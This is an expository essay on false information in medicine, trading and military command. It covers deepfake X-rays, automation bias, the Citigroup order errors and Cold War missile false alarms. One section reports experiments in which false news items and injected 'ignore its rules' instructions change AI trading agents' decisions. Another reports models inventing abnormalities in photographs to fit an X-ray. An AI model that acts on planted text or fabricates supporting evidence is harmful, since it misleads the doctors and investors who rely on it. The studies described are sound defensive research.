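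Seven of the 17 radiologists noticed without a warning that some images were artificial. News reports often give this as 41 per cent, which is easy to misread as the share of fakes detected. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that after a warning, the radiologists sorted 75 per cent of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58 to 92 per cent. Years of experience made no difference. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* gives the scores of four AI models on the same task. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, scored 85 per cent and GPT-5 scored 83, but Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60.

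Fake X-rays are harder to spot when they are made from real ones. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two newer image generators to add disease to normal chest X-rays or create diseased ones from a text description alone. Four radiologists, who knew to look for fakes, correctly identified as fake 56 per cent of the images made from text and 34 per cent of those based on a real X-ray. They also mistook 7.6 per cent of real images for fakes.

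Four-fifths of the images in that study were fake. If 1 X-ray in 1,000 were a fake based on a real image, and radiologists caught fakes and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the study, fewer than 1 in 200 of the X-rays they flagged would be fake. A hospital could not investigate so many false alarms.

Wang and colleagues then returned to the fakes that were based on real X-rays. They showed each radiologist the ones he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In practice, the nearest equivalent to this test is comparing an X-ray with the patient's own earlier one. That should help detect an image of a different or invented person, but it would help less if the forger started with that patient's real X-ray, because the ribs and heart would match.

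For some kinds of image, a warning may not help. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3 per cent of synthetic brain scans as synthetic, but also 16.7 per cent of real ones, so their suspicion was almost no evidence that a scan was fake. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025), four readers did no better than chance at telling real bone scans from synthetic ones.

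Special-purpose software may detect fake medical images better than human experts do. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents a program that outperformed them on images from twelve generators. Forgers can switch to a generator that the program's developers did not include, so hospitals would have to keep testing the program on images from new generators.

Text in an image's record can also mislead general AI models that judge the two together. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) kept each image the same and changed one line of text about its source. When the line said that an AI tool had edited a real image, the models' accuracy on real images fell by 61.1 per cent on average. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had recognised 97.6 per cent of the real chest X-rays in one collection, but it recognised none after the change. A line naming a hospital as the source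 made some models worse at detecting fakes.

It was partly reasonable for the models to rely on a line saying that AI had edited an image, because such a line is evidence of editing. But anyone who can edit the record can write that line, so an insurer's model could reject a genuine claim because of one false line. Telling models to ignore the line hardly helped. Chiu and colleagues had more success by replacing it with "Unknown" and asking again. If the verdict changed, their program discarded the line and relied on the image, or on the rest of the record if the model's judgment of the image was uncertain. This removes the line's influence, but many of the models were poor at detecting fakes from the image alone.

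### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

False information may also come from the software meant to help. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

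The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so they could have found each error. A real tool would probably be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, but rarer errors are easier to miss.

Errors in a chatbot's advice can mislead even doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

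Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If all the harm came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial does not measure how the doctors would have done without it.

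*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The doctors who benefit most from AI advice may therefore be the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a second trial. The 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average rating that three AI models from different families gave the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

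This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so there was little reason to expect the three models to make the same ones. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own may be harder to catch with the lights, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. When they do, a green light would make a doctor more confident in a mistake.

### Invented details in a patient's history

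Language models often treat a false detail in their input as true. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put one invented item, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease, into each of a set of patient histories. They counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the item as if it were real.

The models failed in 50 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average failure rate from 66 to 44 per cent. Omar and colleagues report that it lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the models, from 53 to 23 per cent. Making the models' answers less random did not significantly reduce errors.

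A warning can work here because a model with medical training data can flag a disease name it has never encountered, such as the made-up "Harlan-Voss syndrome". An ordinary potassium result entered from another patient's record offers no such clue. A prompt to be suspicious might lead the model to recommend a repeat test, but it might also lead it to question many true results.

The failure rate is also a poor measure of how much harm the errors would cause. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They graded the errors by what would happen if a clinician acted on them, since an invented treatment protocol can injure a patient, while an invented citation usually only wastes a doctor's time.

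### Models that make two images agree

Current models can also invent details themselves to make one piece of evidence fit another. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee et al., 2026) tested three of the strongest models of autumn 2026 on 40 real chest X-rays, each paired with two synthetic photographs of one person. One photograph showed a sign of the disease the X-ray suggested, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox. The other showed something similar but unrelated, such as ordinary acne.

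The table gives the share of unrelated photographs in which each model reported a medically significant abnormality that was not there.

| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with X-ray |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |

Given only the photograph of acne, Claude wrote that there were no blisters. When the same photograph came with an X-ray that suggested chickenpox pneumonia, it described blisters at different stages. GPT-6 Astra identified pale-yellow nail polish in another photograph, but when that photograph came with an X-ray that fitted yellow nail syndrome, it reported thickened, discoloured nails.

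When the two images pointed to the same disease, the X-ray helped all three models describe the photograph more accurately. But if a model uses the X-ray to interpret the photograph and then cites the photograph as separate support for the diagnosis, it counts the X-ray twice, and a doctor who reads the answer will think that two independent sources agree.

With only 40 unrelated photographs, the figures are imprecise, and Gemini's increase could be due to chance. The grading also relied on another AI model. Still, the results suggest having the model describe each image separately before it sees them together. This would keep the X-ray from influencing the description of the photograph, but the models invented abnormalities in at least a quarter of the unrelated photographs even without an X-ray.

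## Trading: false news, false prices and mistyped orders

The price may move while a trader checks a headline, whereas a doctor who doubts a blood result can usually order another test before acting on it.

Suppose a share trades at $100 when a headline reports that police have arrested the company's chief executive. The price will fall to $95 within two minutes if the news is true, and soon return to $100 if it is false. A shareholder who sells in the first second gets $99. She saves $4 if the news is true and loses $1 if it is false, because buying the share back then costs $100. Selling at once is worthwhile if the chance that the headline is true is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If she spends two minutes checking first, she avoids the $1 loss but gives up the $4 saving, because the price will already be $95 if the headline is true.

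If every shareholder reasons like this, a headline with a 25 per cent chance of being true will set off a rush to sell, even though most sellers think it is probably false. Each seller considers only her own dollar and ignores the harm she does to others by pushing the price down.

Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026) reports that Truth Social, the network where President Donald Trump posts, charges firms up to $1.2 million a year for split-second early access. Axios tracked 269 posts that mentioned Iran or the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war with Iran. Oil futures moved by an average of 0.73 per cent in the five minutes after a post, compared with 0.2 per cent in an ordinary five minutes. The effect shrank over the months, so traders may have been learning to discount the source.

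### The hacked Associated Press account, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1 per cent, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that S&P 500 companies lost $136 billion in market value within three minutes.

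ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that about 4,000 people shared the post in the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account. But software probably did more than people to move prices so fast. The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* blames trading programs that scan headlines.

AP announced at 1:12 that the report was false (Associated Press, 2013). Its White House correspondent told reporters waiting for a briefing that hackers had taken over the account. The president's press secretary added that he had just been with Obama, who was fine (The Washington Times, 2013). That made him a fully independent source. By 1:45 the Dow was firmly higher for the day (WYSU, *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market*, 2013).

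Most of the $136 billion was never a real loss, because investors who didn't trade lost nothing. People who sold during those minutes lost money to whoever bought from them.

### The false tariff headline, 2025

On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of new American tariffs. A Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs, but Hassett did not say that Trump was considering one.

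About two hours later, an account on X with some 800 followers reported the supposed pause, in the earliest such post that Euronews (2025) found. Dozens of accounts with verification badges repeated the claim, and at about 10:12 traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange began to cheer, according to Michigan Public (2025). A minute later the claim appeared on "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News.

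Axios reported that at about 10:14 the television channel CNBC mentioned the claim while trying to explain why prices were rising. One presenter noted that the source was unclear. Another said on air, "I think we can go with this headline." Reuters then published a story that credited CNBC.

This was circular reporting, as with Curveball's claims. Walter Bloomberg had cited Reuters, Reuters had cited CNBC, and CNBC had picked up a headline from X to explain a rally that the headline was contributing to. Even the rising market could have looked like confirmation.

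The S&P 500 had opened 4.7 per cent down and peaked at 3.4 per cent up. It gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the story, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. CNBC corrected itself within about 20 minutes, and Reuters withdrew its story, PolitiFact reports.

The index closed 0.2 per cent down, so an investor who bought at the top had lost about 3.5 per cent by the end of the day. Traders who had bet on a fall and closed their positions during the rally also lost money.

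Hassett's interview had been public for nearly two hours, and anyone could have checked it within minutes to see whether he had said this. The market moved $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. As with the SEC's false bitcoin post, a plausibility check would have helped little, because the claim was plausible. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause that excluded China.

### A false post from the right account, 2026

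On 10 March 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on X that the US Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war had almost closed. The price of American crude fell by as much as 19 per cent, and an exchange-traded fund tied to oil lost $84 million of its value in ten minutes, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*. Wright deleted the post, the White House said no escort had taken place, and the Energy Department blamed a wrongly captioned video.

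At 1:40 p.m. oil was about $81 a barrel, 14 per cent below Monday's settlement price, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). The post may not explain the whole fall. Oil had reached $119 on Monday and dropped by nearly $34 within hours after Trump said the war was almost over.

Authentication would not have caught this post, because it came from Energy Secretary Wright's genuine account. Sources with their own information about the strait corrected it. Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker* reports that a journalist cited military sources who said there had been no escort, and that Iran's Fars news agency said the same. Fars and the American military had opposite interests in the war, which made their agreement more convincing. Bloomberg had first reported the escort based only on Wright's post.

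### A true price that misstated an asset's value

Prices can mislead, just as news can. On the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, traders can borrow against coins they deposit as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, the exchange liquidates the trader's position, closing it and selling the collateral. Some traders had deposited USDe, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar.

On 10 October 2025 cryptocurrency prices crashed, and USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on Curve, another trading venue. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance valued collateral at its own exchange's prices, so it began to liquidate traders who would have been safe at Curve's price.

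A trader might have 100,000 USDe on deposit, owe $80,000, and face liquidation if the deposit is worth less than $90,000. If the price of USDe drops from $1 to $0.65, her deposit drops from $100,000 to $65,000, and the exchange sells it. The sale pushes the price down further on the same exchange, which may bring the next borrower below her limit.

People did trade USDe at $0.65 on Binance. That price was a fair estimate of what Binance could get for USDe on its own exchange that minute, which a lender that has to sell at once needs to know. But Binance in effect treated it as what USDe was worth, and it was a poor estimate of that because holders could sell USDe for much more elsewhere.

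Binance denied that the fall in USDe had caused the wider crash. Its records put the market's low point at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the severe fall in USDe after 21:36, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). If those times are right, the severe fall in USDe came too late to have caused the crash, but that does not excuse the liquidations that followed.

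Binance acknowledged technical issues and paid about $283 million. Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that it then promised another $300 million to traders whose positions had been liquidated. The first scheme paid traders who had used USDe or two other affected coins as collateral between 21:36 and 22:16 the difference between their liquidation price and the market price at midnight. People who had bought the coins cheaply kept their profits, according to The Block (2025), so Binance bore much of the loss.

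### Combining prices

Exchanges and lenders can reduce such errors by combining several prices. If three venues quote $0.65, $0.99 and $1.00, the average is $0.88 and the trader in the example still loses her deposit. The median, or middle value, is $0.99, and she keeps it. A median of three tolerates one wrong price, however wrong, and a median of five tolerates two.

A median, like a majority vote, fails if most venues are wrong together. It also counts a venue with almost no trading as much as a busy one, so an attacker may be able to move the median by trading cheaply on a few small venues. Weighting each venue by the amount traded there makes that more expensive, but the weighting can also give a large exchange like Binance the most influence just when its price is wrong.

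Averaging the price over time protects against brief errors. If the price drops from $1 to $0.65, its average over the past hour stays above $0.90 for 17 minutes, so a ten-minute glitch would not cost the trader her deposit. Binance's compensation period lasted 40 minutes, which would have been too long for this average to protect her. The delay also does harm when a fall is real, because for those 17 minutes the lender values a coin worth $0.65 at $0.90 or more.

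Binance chose two other remedies. It added the redemption price (what the issuer pays to take a coin back) to its valuation index and set a soft minimum price for USDe. The redemption price doesn't depend on trading at any exchange, but it is a poor guide to value if the issuer runs out of money. A minimum price is riskier still, because it would hide a real collapse in USDe. *Dune Digest 032* (Armani, 2025) describes a wider debate in which critics faulted Binance for ignoring the larger USDe market elsewhere.

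### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Traders also create false information themselves. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit cost about $7,684, so this became an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA is one of the two British regulators that fined Citigroup over the incident.

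The trader then looked at a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. A data feed had failed and the program had replaced the missing price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole order or override every warning that was not an absolute limit, and overrode them without reading the list. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the warning about the order's total value was at the bottom and contained no figure, because the software could not calculate one without the missing data. The broken feed had also disabled another check. A second window then showed the correct value of the remaining order, about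 $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Share orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by absolute limits on single shares | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended during selling | 242 | $163bn |
| Still for sale when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold | | $1.4bn |

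Automatic controls thus stopped about 94 per cent of the order by value. The trading program also spread the sales over the day, which left time to cancel. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The staff who monitored orders did worse than the limits. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and searched the news for the cause. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team's warning email arrived 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

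The trader found the mistake at 09:07, when they opened a separate display of the desk's overall risk to check a colleague's entry. They expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but the display showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing fast. That figure came from the sales, so neither the failed feed nor the trader's expectation had distorted it.

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had an absolute limit on the total value of a basket of shares, which was $4 billion on the day of the incident. The same limit in London would have stopped the whole order, but the London desk did not have one. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the pandemic in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. It corrected both controls within two weeks.

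### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A check for possible sanctions violations had blocked four small payments to Brazil, and they remained stuck after the bank cleared them. An employee had to enter them on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was already filled with 15 zeros. The employee failed to delete the zeros, and a second official who had to check the payment also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*).

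The second official examined the same kind of entry as the first employee. The third looked at balances, as the trader in 2022 had looked at total risk, and both saw the consequences of the error, but only after the event. The delay did little harm in 2024 because the credit was an internal entry that Citigroup could reverse, and no money left the bank. Citigroup could not take back the shares it had sold in 2022.

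An automatic limit should have stopped this error without relying on any of the three people, because $81 trillion is more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets. Smaller errors are harder to stop this way. The bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year and 13 the year before, but a limit low enough to stop errors of that size would also block some of its genuine payments.

### Limits, price bands and halts

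Brokers and exchanges use three main automatic controls. A pre-trade limit checks an order before it reaches the market. A price band keeps trades in a share close to its recent price. For large American companies, the band is normally 5 per cent either side of the average price over the past five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. If it reaches 20 per cent, the market closes for the day.

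| Control | Can stop | Will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit of $4 billion | An order for $444 billion | An order for $580 million that should be $58 million |
| Price band | A crash in one share after false news about the company | False news that moves many shares a little |
| Market-wide halt | A deep fall in the whole market | The 1 per cent fall of 2013 and the false rally of 2025 |

The 2025 rally could not have triggered a market-wide halt, however large it was, because the rule applies only to falls. None of these controls test whether news is true. Price bands and halts only allow time for someone else to check, and that time may be too short. Five minutes would have been enough for AP's correction in 2013, but CNBC's took up to 20 minutes in 2025.

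The prospect of a halt may also increase selling, because investors who fear being unable to sell may rush to do so before the market reaches the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China, where in January 2016 the exchanges began to halt trading for 15 minutes when a main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days. On the second occasion it fell from the first limit to the second within a couple of minutes of trading resuming, and the regulator abandoned the rule the same week.

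The United States had a better experience with trading halts. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell far enough to halt trading on four days, but it did not go on to reach the 13 per cent limit on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

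The gap between the limits probably matters. In China, a fall of only two more percentage points after the first short pause ended any chance to sell that day, compared with 13 points in the United States. But the two countries' investors and circumstances also differed, and six days of halts are too few to separate these explanations.

### AI trading agents and false headlines

In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts to trade for them. Wang and Saxena tested how this kind of agent responds to false news. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American shares. They added a false item to the agent's news and counted the item as successful if the decision changed. Without false items, the agent's decision never changed in 150 repeated runs.

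False information changed the agent's decision 62 per cent of the time. Text that gave it new instructions, such as to ignore its rules, succeeded only 14 per cent of the time. An agent that resists such instructions may therefore still be misled by false news. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and the other of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, worked on all 15 shares every time. Adding as many as 240 other headlines made no difference in a test on three shares, though none of those headlines contradicted the false one.

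Wang and Saxena also removed the urgent wording or the named source from the arrest report, and its success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. This suggests that the agent judged the report by its style, but they tested those versions on only one share. Such reports would be hard to filter out by style, because real breaking news has the same style.

Using a more capable model did not help much. On a set of five strong attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision 44 per cent of the time and GPT-5 45 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when the researchers marked the items as adversarial, but it changed its decision in 46 per cent of trials when they placed the same items unmarked among ordinary headlines. The unmarked test is more relevant to a real attack, because an attacker would not label the false items.

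They then divided the work among several agents.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false news |
|---|---:|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises the trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate, then the trader decides | 74% |

The debate failed because the analysts talked each other into agreement and the trader took this as confirmation. The aggregator instead compared the false claim with analyses of prices and company accounts, and gave the trader a hedged summary. This arrangement may also lead the trader to ignore startling news that is true, but Wang and Saxena did not test how often that happens. An agent that ignores all startling news would avoid hoaxes but react slowly to a real arrest.

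None of these agents could look anything up, so the experiment measured how they weigh a claim, not whether they can verify one. A changed decision is also not always a mistake. Given the odds at the start of this section, a shareholder should sell on a report that she thinks is 25 per cent likely to be true.

Other experiments measured smaller or different effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a test in which 69 per cent of fake news items entered into an agent's decision but only 26.7 per cent changed the trade. In another test, attackers altered a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text, and annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 points at worst.

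A victim does not always lose money, which makes the attack harder to notice. Wang and Saxena fed an agent favorable but false news every day for two months. Starting with $10,000, the agent ended with $1,309 more on average than it would have had without the false news, because the news led it to buy shares that happened to rise. It also took much larger risks than its owner had chosen.

Limits outside the model may be more dependable than the model's judgment. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave coordinated fake news to an agent that was free to adapt its strategy and to one that followed a fixed procedure. The adaptive agent did much worse than it had with real news. The fixed-procedure agent's returns stayed fairly stable, although the fake news still influenced its decisions. Wang and Saxena propose a cap on how much any one unconfirmed report can change an agent's holdings. In their tests, a single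 false item typically moved about $16,000 of the $20,000 the agent could spend. A cap of 10 per cent would have reduced that to $2,000 without anyone having to decide whether the news was true. But many agents read the same feeds, and if 100,000 of them each sold $2,000 of the same share within a few seconds, the sales would still total $200 million.

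## Military command: false warnings and wrong targets

The stakes are higher in military command than in financial trading, because an officer who acts on a false missile warning or a false entry in a target list can kill people who posed no threat. She may have only minutes to check the information.

### Two sensors that measure different things

During the Cold War, a ballistic missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could have taken much less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American armed forces planned to use that time. Satellites would detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's burning motor soon after launch, and ground radars would detect the missile itself a few minutes later.

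Two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The armed forces call this "dual phenomenology" and still rely on it.

Satellites and radars make different mistakes. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar would find no missile. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. A second radar next to it would probably have picked up the same echoes, while a satellite looking for burning rocket motors would have found none.

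Suppose two kinds of sensor each falsely report a mass attack once a year, for ten minutes. If their errors are independent, the false reports will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if both kinds send their data through one computer, and a fault in that computer produces both false reports at once every ten years, commanders will see a false attack confirmed that often.

Most false detections never reach senior commanders. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a "threat assessment" conference, which brings in senior commanders. One of the four involved real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had launched in training. Nobody had ever called the final kind of conference, which includes the president.

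Commanders may not have time to wait for radar. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 American instruction that treats regional warnings differently from warnings of an attack on North America. Because regional missiles have such short flights, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power research group, warned that ground radars cannot track new low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to give warning. Radar might confirm an attack by those weapons only when it was too late to respond.

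### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a massive Soviet attack. The false warning came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain or reproduce how the simulation had moved to the live display.

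A plausibility check would not have helped much, because the programmers had designed the simulation to resemble a real attack. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the display showed an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles.

The officers found the error by comparing the display with the sensors, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Some of this data reached the other command posts directly, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. A conference judged the warning false less than six minutes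 after the first alarm. NORAD's own all-clear took eight minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had. Brown had better access to the records but also had a reason to reassure the president.

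### A chip that replaced zeros with twos, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. The number soon jumped to 200.

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open, using the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and its staff had no display of the outgoing messages.

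Officers had several ways to tell that the warning was false. The satellites and radars showed no missiles. The command posts were receiving different numbers, when a true report would have given them all the same ones. The sequence also made no sense, because the Pentagon's display at one point showed 220 land-based missiles that had all landed already, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

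SAC had nevertheless told its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes. Under the action threshold, this was reasonable even on weak evidence, because crews can switch engines off again and bombers that stay on the ground may not survive an attack. But Soviet officers might have seen the alert and responded with one of their own. When reporters asked the Pentagon about this risk, an official could not rule it out. An airborne command post in the Pacific also took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the threat conference itself required its crew to prepare for take-off.

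The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Engineers changed the software to catch a repeat, but the fix failed on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It later added a form of checksum to its messages and stopped using the attack format to test its lines. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

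The best-known story about these alarms probably happened in June. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. call that about 250 missiles were on their way, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and the memoir it quotes attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits that date. Kimball dates it to 3 June, which fits the calls better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and SAC's display showed 200 missiles and then another 2,020.

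Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, said in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments may be right, since many decisions come between starting a bomber's engines and dropping a bomb. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, when officers would have had more reason to believe the false warnings.

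False alarms can also hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers, who spent much of the incident looking for the fault, could have handled an attack that followed a burst of erroneous data. Brown wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Historians have fewer records of the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 and rely largely on what the officers involved said years later. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a centre near Moscow that received data from new warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting from high clouds had probably caused a satellite's false readings. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls this the autumn equinox incident.

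During the 1979 and 1980 alarms, American satellites detected nothing, which was immediate evidence against an attack. In 1983, the Soviet satellite system itself raised the alarm, and ground radars could not have detected real missiles until many minutes after launch. Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system.

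In 1983, the Soviet Union could expect 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The United States was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets in as little as eight minutes.

| Alarm | Comparison that exposed the error | Time taken | What a shorter deadline would have removed |
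|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | NORAD's display with the sensors | About 1 minute for the first doubts, under 6 for a verdict | With 3 minutes, the joint verdict |
| June 1980 | The displays with the sensors and with each other | Minutes for the officers to reject it, 32 to end the conference | With 1 minute, most of the comparison between command posts |
| September 1983 | The report with Petrov's idea of a real attack, and later with radar | Minutes for Petrov, longer for radar | With 8 minutes, probably the radar check |

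### How far Petrov's decision supports human review

Petrov's decision is a popular argument for keeping people in charge of such systems. It shows that a person can stop a false warning for reasons the software's designers did not include. He knew the satellites were new, doubted their reliability, and had an idea of how a nuclear war would start.

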